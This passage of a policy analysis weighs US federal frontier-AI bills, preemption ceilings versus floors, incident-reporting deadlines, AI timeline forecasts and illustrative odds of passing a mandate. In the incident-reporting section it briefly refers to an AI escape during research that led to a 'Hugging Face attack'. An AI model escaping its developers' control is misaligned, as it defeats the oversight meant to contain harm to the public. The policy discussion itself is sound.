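Another provision could weaken the law over time by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Developers are learning to get more from the same amount of computation, so a model trained with less than 10^26 operations may eventually be as dangerous as today's largest ones. Only Congress could bring such a model under the federal rules. A state's power to cover it would depend on whether courts thought the state's law concerned "frontier AI".

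Both versions would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Developers would not share this protection. But verifiers would lose a strong reason to assess models more carefully, because state courts could no longer hold them liable for their mistakes.

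### One incident under different laws

New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Suppose that on 1 March 2028 a developer discovers a serious incident involving an unreleased model in its own laboratory. The incident falls under every law in the table but puts nobody in immediate danger.

| | When the report is due | Could New York later demand reports within 24 hours? |
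| --- | --- | --- |
| No federal law | 4 March, to New York | Yes |
| June draft (a three-year ceiling) | 16 March, to the institute | Not until the federal law expired |
| FRONTIER Act of July (a permanent ceiling) | 4 March, to the Under Secretary | No |
| A floor with the same 72-hour deadline | 4 March, to the Under Secretary | Yes |

Under the June draft, New York would have lost 12 days. If the developer had already released the model, the state could have argued that its rule still applied because it dealt with events after deployment. That argument would fail for accidents during research, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack.

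Under the July bill, New York would lose little at first because the federal deadline is also 72 hours. But if experience later showed that this was too long, New York legislators could not shorten the deadline, and Congress has found it hard to pass any AI law.

A federal floor would matter most in states with weaker rules or none. California usually allows 15 days, so its residents would benefit from a 72-hour federal deadline, and New York could still set stricter rules.

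Companies worry that a federal floor would make them file several reports about the same event. State laws already reduce this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, the laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers meet certain state duties by complying with federal ones that are at least roughly as strict. A company that reported to the federal government within 72 hours might therefore not have to send New York a separate report. If New York shortened its deadline to 24 hours, the federal deadline would no longer be strict enough, and the company would have to meet New York's.

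### Who supported each version

The June draft divided groups that had campaigned together for the institute. The Information Technology Industry Council, which had presented the July 2024 letter with ARI, supported the draft, as did the Business Software Alliance. The labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge were among those that raised concerns about the draft's limits on state law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

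The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Hendrix reports. Preemption also had opponents on the right, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act was better received. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, praised it for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier risks. He also liked the flexibility it gains by leaving detailed technical standards out of the statute.

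In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Brad Carson objected that preemption would start at once, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. He also objected to the lack of an end date and feared that courts might apply the preemption clause to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

Carson's other main concern was the federal standard. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the developer would make that judgement first. A company with billions of dollars at stake could easily overestimate the benefits. A verifier would review the largest companies' safeguards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model if the danger was imminent, but ARI still wanted Congress to take the initial release decision seriously.

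Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, wanted something that could pass before the session ended. He called it "not perfect" and "only the first step" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That approach is reasonable for a federal floor, because states can take the next step if Congress doesn't, but a permanent ceiling would leave every later step on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports to Congress.

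### The November elections and the rewrite

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December. At the time, the bill had only been referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The 3 November elections changed who will decide its future. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, when Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker. Lau and colleagues report that Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

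On 19 November Trahan released a new summary of the FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast, so companies and states could not yet tell how a court would decide which of two laws was more protective. That decision could be difficult if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but accepted much less detail in them.

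Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes and still hoped for a vote on the wider package before January. If Republicans brought the bill to a vote in December, it could therefore contain the July ceiling, while the next House majority preferred a floor.

A floor would still be hard to enact. With 56 senators, Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Republicans like Roy might prefer a floor to a ceiling because it leaves more to the states, but they might also oppose federal regulation of companies. CCIA and other trade groups may see little reason to support a national law that leaves stricter state laws standing.

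### Whether to accept a ceiling now

Before the elections, advocates had some reason to accept the July bill, because Republicans controlled Congress and the next preemption bill might have included no federal duties. From January, the House will have a large Democratic majority and is very unlikely to pass a moratorium on state laws without such duties, so waiting is less risky for advocates.

A simple calculation shows how much the risk of a moratorium could matter. Suppose an advocate values a federal floor at 100 points, the July ceiling at 60, the present state laws alone at 40, and a bare moratorium at zero. These numbers are invented, and someone who thought little of state laws would choose others. If refusing the ceiling carried a 20 percent risk of a moratorium, the advocate would need about a 47 percent chance of a floor to justify waiting. Without that risk, about 33 percent would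 be enough.

State elections also gave advocates more to lose by accepting a ceiling. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and gained attorney general offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio. More states may now be willing to pass frontier laws, which a permanent ceiling would block. If several passed them, companies would have a stronger reason to accept a federal floor, or at least to offer more in exchange for a ceiling.

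The bill's history gives advocates some evidence that refusing can work. Between June and November, the sponsors shortened the deadline for incident reports, added emergency powers, narrowed preemption and, in Trahan's version, made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed both versions, credited advice from researchers and civil society groups for the improvements made by July. But the Hugging Face attack and the elections also pushed legislators in this direction, and advocates can't count on similar pressure next year.

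Waiting has drawbacks even if it succeeds. States without frontier laws would have no such duties in the meantime, and no federal official would have the emergency powers in the July bill. The Justice Department could also keep challenging the state laws advocates were relying on. A Democratic majority might then spend 2027 on investigations and pass nothing.

These reasons for waiting don't apply to a bill that only establishes the institute. Advocates could accept that bill in December and still seek a floor in January, although the rule on volunteered information would make some evidence harder for states to use. In June, Brian Babin, the Science Committee's chairman, warned against undermining future progress on the institute's bill. He was speaking about the institute's budget and staff, but his advice applies at least as well to preemption. His committee passed the institute's bill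 unanimously, while every attempt to override state AI laws had failed by early December.

Obernolte's plan for a combined vote could force advocates to choose anyway. A group might endorse the institute's bill and then see it combined with the July ceiling, with the endorsement still in place. Advocates could avoid this by telling sponsors now that they support the institute only in a bill without a ceiling.

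## How each choice fares if little time is left

Refusing a weak bill makes sense only if there is time to get a better one. An advocate with **short timelines** expects AI systems that could cause a catastrophe to arrive within a few years, so a law that took effect in 2032 would be too late. An advocate who expects those systems in the 2040s has time to try again if several bills fail in Congress.

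### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, forecasts when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning that it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, in 2047. Both dates assume AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely.

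The two groups were forecasting different things. The panel counted a system as AGI only if it outperformed a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could replace a company's programmers years before it met that standard. It could also become dangerous sooner, since a system that is very good at hacking could do harm even if it were bad at accounting.

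Forecasts that were already short became much shorter in November. In August, AI Futures Project forecaster Brendan Halstead still gave only a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Then METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data Anthropic had provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

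Five days after METR published its estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, coding is automated before research, so the new forecast also implies an automated coder by the end of 2027.

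There are good reasons to be cautious about the claim that little time is left. METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that AI does much less in real work at OpenAI and Google than the fast forecasts imply, and that OpenAI's figures improved far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

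There is also some reason to doubt the panel's late dates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less. The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate.

### How long laws have taken

New laws take time even when they succeed. The table shows how long it took to go from a first bill to a binding duty, and how long the institute took to reach its first agreements.

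| | Start | Result | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Wiener introduces SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 23 months |
| New York | Legislators introduce the RAISE Act, March 2025 | The act takes effect, January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois | The legislature that passed SB 315 first meets, January 2025 | SB 315 becomes law, 2026 | Under 24 months, to enactment only |
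| European Union | The European Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Duties on general-purpose models begin, August 2025 | 51 months |
| The institute | The Commerce Department announces it, November 2023 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign voluntary agreements, August 2024 | 10 months |

These figures depend on the starting date. SB 53 took only about a year, from January 2025 to January 2026, but its sponsors had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047. A state that copies an existing law might also take about a year.

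The table also leaves out campaigns that haven't succeeded, so it makes legislating look faster than it is. A codification bill has been before Congress for 32 months, since April 2024, and bills with binding duties have been there for at least two years. Neither campaign has produced a law, so nobody knows how long either kind of federal law takes to pass.

Voluntary testing was faster than binding requirements only for the most cooperative companies. The institute got its first agreements much sooner than any government imposed a duty, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI didn't sign until May 2026, 30 months after the institute was founded. California took less time than that to bind every developer its law covers, including any that would never have volunteered.

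A federal mandate would probably also need time to take effect. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in June 2027, large developers would have until June 2028 to meet its main duties. The superhuman researcher that Lifland and colleagues forecast could arrive before then.

Even June 2027 may be optimistic. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion held on 1 December 2026. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center didn't expect a president to sign one in that time. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA expected some movement but doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

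### An illustrative calculation

A small model shows how much the choice depends on time. The probabilities in it are guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose advocates who seek a mandate first have a 25 percent chance of getting one in each two-year Congress. Those who first write the institute into law spend the next Congress on that and don't seek a mandate. They then have a 40 percent chance in each later Congress, because the institute gives legislators trained staff and better evidence. Those who pursue both at once have a 20 percent chance in the next Congress, because they divide their effort, and 40 percent in each one after that.

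The chance of having a mandate after *n* Congresses is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the chance of success in the first Congress, *p*₂ the chance in the second if the first has failed, and so on. The terms in brackets are the chances of failure, and multiplying them gives the chance that every Congress fails. For mandate first, the chance of success within two Congresses is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 44 percent.

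| Choice | Chance in each Congress | By January 2029 | By January 2031 | By January 2033 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate first | 25%, 25%, 25% | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| Codify first, if the statute helps a later mandate | 0%, 40%, 40% | 0% | 40% | 64% |
| Codify first, if the statute hurts a later mandate | 0%, 20%, 20% | 0% | 20% | 36% |
| Both, if the statute helps a later mandate | 20%, 40%, 40% | 20% | 52% | 71% |

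Mandate first leads codify first in 2029 because its supporters try to pass a mandate in a Congress that the others skip. Codify first moves ahead by 2033 only because the institute's statute is assumed to raise the chance of a mandate in each later Congress from 25 to 40 percent. If the chance rose only to 30 percent, codify first wouldn't move ahead until 2039. Experiments on voluntary measures suggest that the statute might instead make legislators feel that they have dealt with AI. The chance could then fall to 20 percent, and codify first would never catch up.

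Pursuing both does best from 2031 onwards because dividing the effort lowers the chance of a mandate by only five points in the first Congress, while the statute raises it by 15 points in each later one. Without that increase, the chance would stay at 20 percent in each Congress. The cumulative chance would then reach 49 percent by 2033 and would be lower than under "mandate first" throughout.

The rows in which the statute helps also assume that Congress passes it by January 2029. This is optimistic, because Congress let two codification bills expire in 2024. Suppose instead that the codification bill might fail, and that advocates would then seek a mandate, which would have a 25 percent chance of passing in each Congress. By 2033, codifying first would beat seeking a mandate first only if the codification bill had at least a 69 percent chance of passing. Pursuing both would beat seeking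 a mandate first even if the bill's chance were as low as about 17 percent, because advocates would have been working on a mandate all along.

Trump's veto power shifts the result toward codifying the institute first. He will be president for the whole of the next Congress, so a mandate may have much less than a 25 percent chance of passing before 2029, however hard advocates try. If the chance is 10 percent, pressing for a mandate first gives only a 33 percent chance of getting one by 2031, compared with 40 percent for codifying first if the statute helps. Advocates may therefore lose less by not pressing for a mandate in the next Congress than they would in a later one.

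On the other hand, legislators have become more interested. Saxena reported that in September Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Their party will control the schedule from January, but the president could still veto a bill.

### How sure an advocate must be about timelines

Few people are certain how much time is left, so an advocate has to weigh the early dates in the table against the later ones. Suppose the deadline for a useful mandate is equally likely to be January 2029 or January 2033. The useful chance for mandate first is then about 41 percent, halfway between 25 percent for the earlier deadline and 58 percent for the later one. Codify first gets 32 percent and pursuing both gets 46 percent, if the statute helps.

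Under the same assumptions, codifying the institute first is better than seeking a mandate first only for someone who puts the chance of the early deadline below about 20 percent. Pursuing both at once is better than seeking a mandate first as long as that chance is below about 73 percent. An advocate who accepts the November forecast and thinks a mandate must be in place before a superhuman AI researcher exists should therefore not codify first, even if the statute would help later.

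Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must not depend on the crucial events coming after 2027, but must also not fail if they do. Pursuing the voluntary institute and binding requirements together fits this advice better than pursuing one before the other, because it attempts a mandate early and still builds something for later. It loses that advantage if legislators pass only the voluntary half.

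With long timelines, the order of the two campaigns matters much less. An advocate who accepts the panel's median of around 2050 has 11 Congresses to work with before January 2049. By then, mandate first would have a 96 percent chance of success, and codify first would have a 99 percent chance if the statute helps or 89 percent if it hurts. The quality of the mandate would matter more than the order of the campaigns.

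Those high figures depend on treating each Congress as an independent chance, but many of the same senators and companies would be there each time. If they blocked three mandates in a row, advocates should probably conclude that each had less than a 25 percent chance from the start.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model gives the institute no value of its own. Yet the institute could test a dangerous AI system next month, while a mandate might still be waiting for a committee hearing. For someone who expects little time is left, this is a strong reason to fund the existing institute, though writing it into law wouldn't make testing happen any sooner.

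METR's review at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can learn a lot without legal powers. METR's researchers persuaded several forecasters to move their forecasts by years. According to KSL, METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated how fast development was accelerating. But Anthropic had invited the researchers in and decided what they could publish. A government with only voluntary access could face the same limits, and might have less freedom than METR to talk about them.

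A mandate can also pass quickly and work badly. At the December panel, Schruers argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and which standards it would apply. If Congress required audits without doing so, two auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions, and a company could hire the more lenient one. Schruers represents companies that would have to pay for the audits, but his point is fair. According to Keith, Butler doubted that existing agencies had the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

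If Congress had to act quickly, a duty to report safety incidents would be easier to write than a federal review that can stop a release. California and New York have already defined safety incidents and set deadlines for reporting them, and Congress could copy their wording. It has no such model for the review.

Legislators can also correct an early law, as New York did with the RAISE Act before any company had to obey it. Mistakes in a federal law are harder to correct, especially if the law also bars states from acting. Fiefia objected to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

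Advocates for waiting can point to the European Union. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Legislators added those rules during negotiations. If the EU had finished its law in 2022, it would probably have needed to amend it almost at once. But while the negotiations continued, companies developed and released such models without the duties that the law eventually imposed.

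Saxena reports that Liccardo thinks Congress is repeating the mistake it made with social media by waiting for documented harm before it acts. Waiting also produces useful evidence only if someone collects it and can share it, which is a reason to require incident reports early.

The model also assumes a fixed deadline, although policy could move it. The forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows development. A mandate that made companies pause to fix serious risks would give Congress more time for everything else, including the institute. Requiring companies only to publish risk plans would slow them much less.

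Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Neither a statute for a voluntary institute nor a requirement for audits or incident reports would achieve this. The Sanders-Casar bill comes closer, but its pause would apply only within the United States.
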